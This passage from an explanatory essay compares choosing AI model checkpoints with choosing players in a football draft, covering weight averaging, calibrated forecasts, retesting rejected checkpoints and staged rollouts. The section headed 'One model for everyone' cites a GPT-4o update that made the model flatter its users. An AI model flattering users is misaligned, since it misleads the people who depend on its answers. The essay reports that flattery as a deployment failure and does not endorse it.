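*N* is the number of runs and *K* is the number of checkpoints per run, with similar checkpoints counted as less than one each. The table uses invented values of 4 for the shared error, 3 for the run error and 3 for the fluctuation.

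| What the developer keeps | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| Average of 3 checkpoints from one run | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| Average of 1 checkpoint from each of 3 runs | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
| Average of 3 checkpoints from each of 3 runs | 4 + 1 + 0.3 = 5.3 |

Averaging more checkpoints from one run can't remove an error that persists throughout that run, and no averaging can remove an error that all the runs share. Splitting the budget among more runs makes each one shorter, which may leave the models less well trained, so the shared error can grow.

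In practice, the gain was tiny. With the same total amount of training, the merged model scored 68.72 on average, against 68.55 for the best merge from one long run. Both figures come from the best configuration the researchers tried for each method, so luck may have inflated them. Merging three full-length runs raised the score to 68.96, but that took three times as much training. Across pairs of runs, merging helped most when training had moved the weights in different directions (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.80).

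Averaging weights is only partly like trading down. Both rely less on a single candidate, but a team that trades down gains because other teams give up too much for early picks, and a developer has no such trading partner. The team also gets separate players who compete for places on the field, while averaging produces a single model. Averaging is more like combining several scouts' opinions of one player, which partly cancels their independent mistakes but keeps any bias they all share.

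### Forecasts and rejected candidates

Before release, a developer can write down how it expects the chosen model to perform in use, how it will measure this, and a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. After ten releases, about eight results should fall inside their ranges. If only four do, the developer was too confident. The written record also makes it harder to change the measure after a disappointing result.

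Records of how past checkpoints did in testing and in use can be used to estimate how much to shrink a score for luck and mismatch together. If checkpoints that led by 2 points in testing have typically led by 0.5 points in use, the next forecast should be about a quarter of the test lead. Keeping the record takes little work, but it grows slowly, and results for old models may be a poor guide to new ones.

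Developers can also learn more from each choice than a football team can. They can rerun a test at will, or try copies of a candidate in many situations at once. During a release, they can give the runner-up to a randomly chosen 1% of users and compare it with the chosen model on the same kind of work in the same week.

Rejected checkpoints are especially useful because they let a developer avoid range restriction, which draft researchers can seldom do. The developer can save 20 checkpoints, including some with low scores, and test them all a few months later on tasks from real use. The correlation between the original scores and the new results then covers the whole range of candidates. Storing 20 checkpoints is affordable, since each takes up 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. However, replaying old tasks can't fully reproduce real use, because a different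 answer might have led the user to ask something else.

### One model for everyone

In other ways, an AI developer is in a worse position than a team. The 32 football teams make different choices, and a bad pick mostly hurts the team that made it. A released model may serve millions of people, and they all get the same flaw at once, as happened with the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

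The candidates also tend to share flaws. If all 20 checkpoints of a run learned the same false claim from the training data, retesting them will only find the best of 20 flawed models, and averaging them will preserve the error. The developer can compare them with candidates from a different run or an earlier model, though these may have learned from the same data.

Football teams eventually see how a player's career turned out, but an AI developer may never find out whether it chose well. A model might write code with a security hole that nobody discovers for years, or give bad advice to people who never report back. The developer's forecast record will stay incomplete for such harms, however carefully it is kept.

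A gradual release limits some of the damage. If a model handles a million tasks a day, a new version given 1% of them would handle 10,000. A flaw that appears once in 5,000 tasks would then have an 86% chance of appearing at least once on the first day, while the old version still handled 99% of the work. But the developer can stop the release in time only if somebody recognizes the failure, and in the GPT-4o case a small trial with users had looked good.
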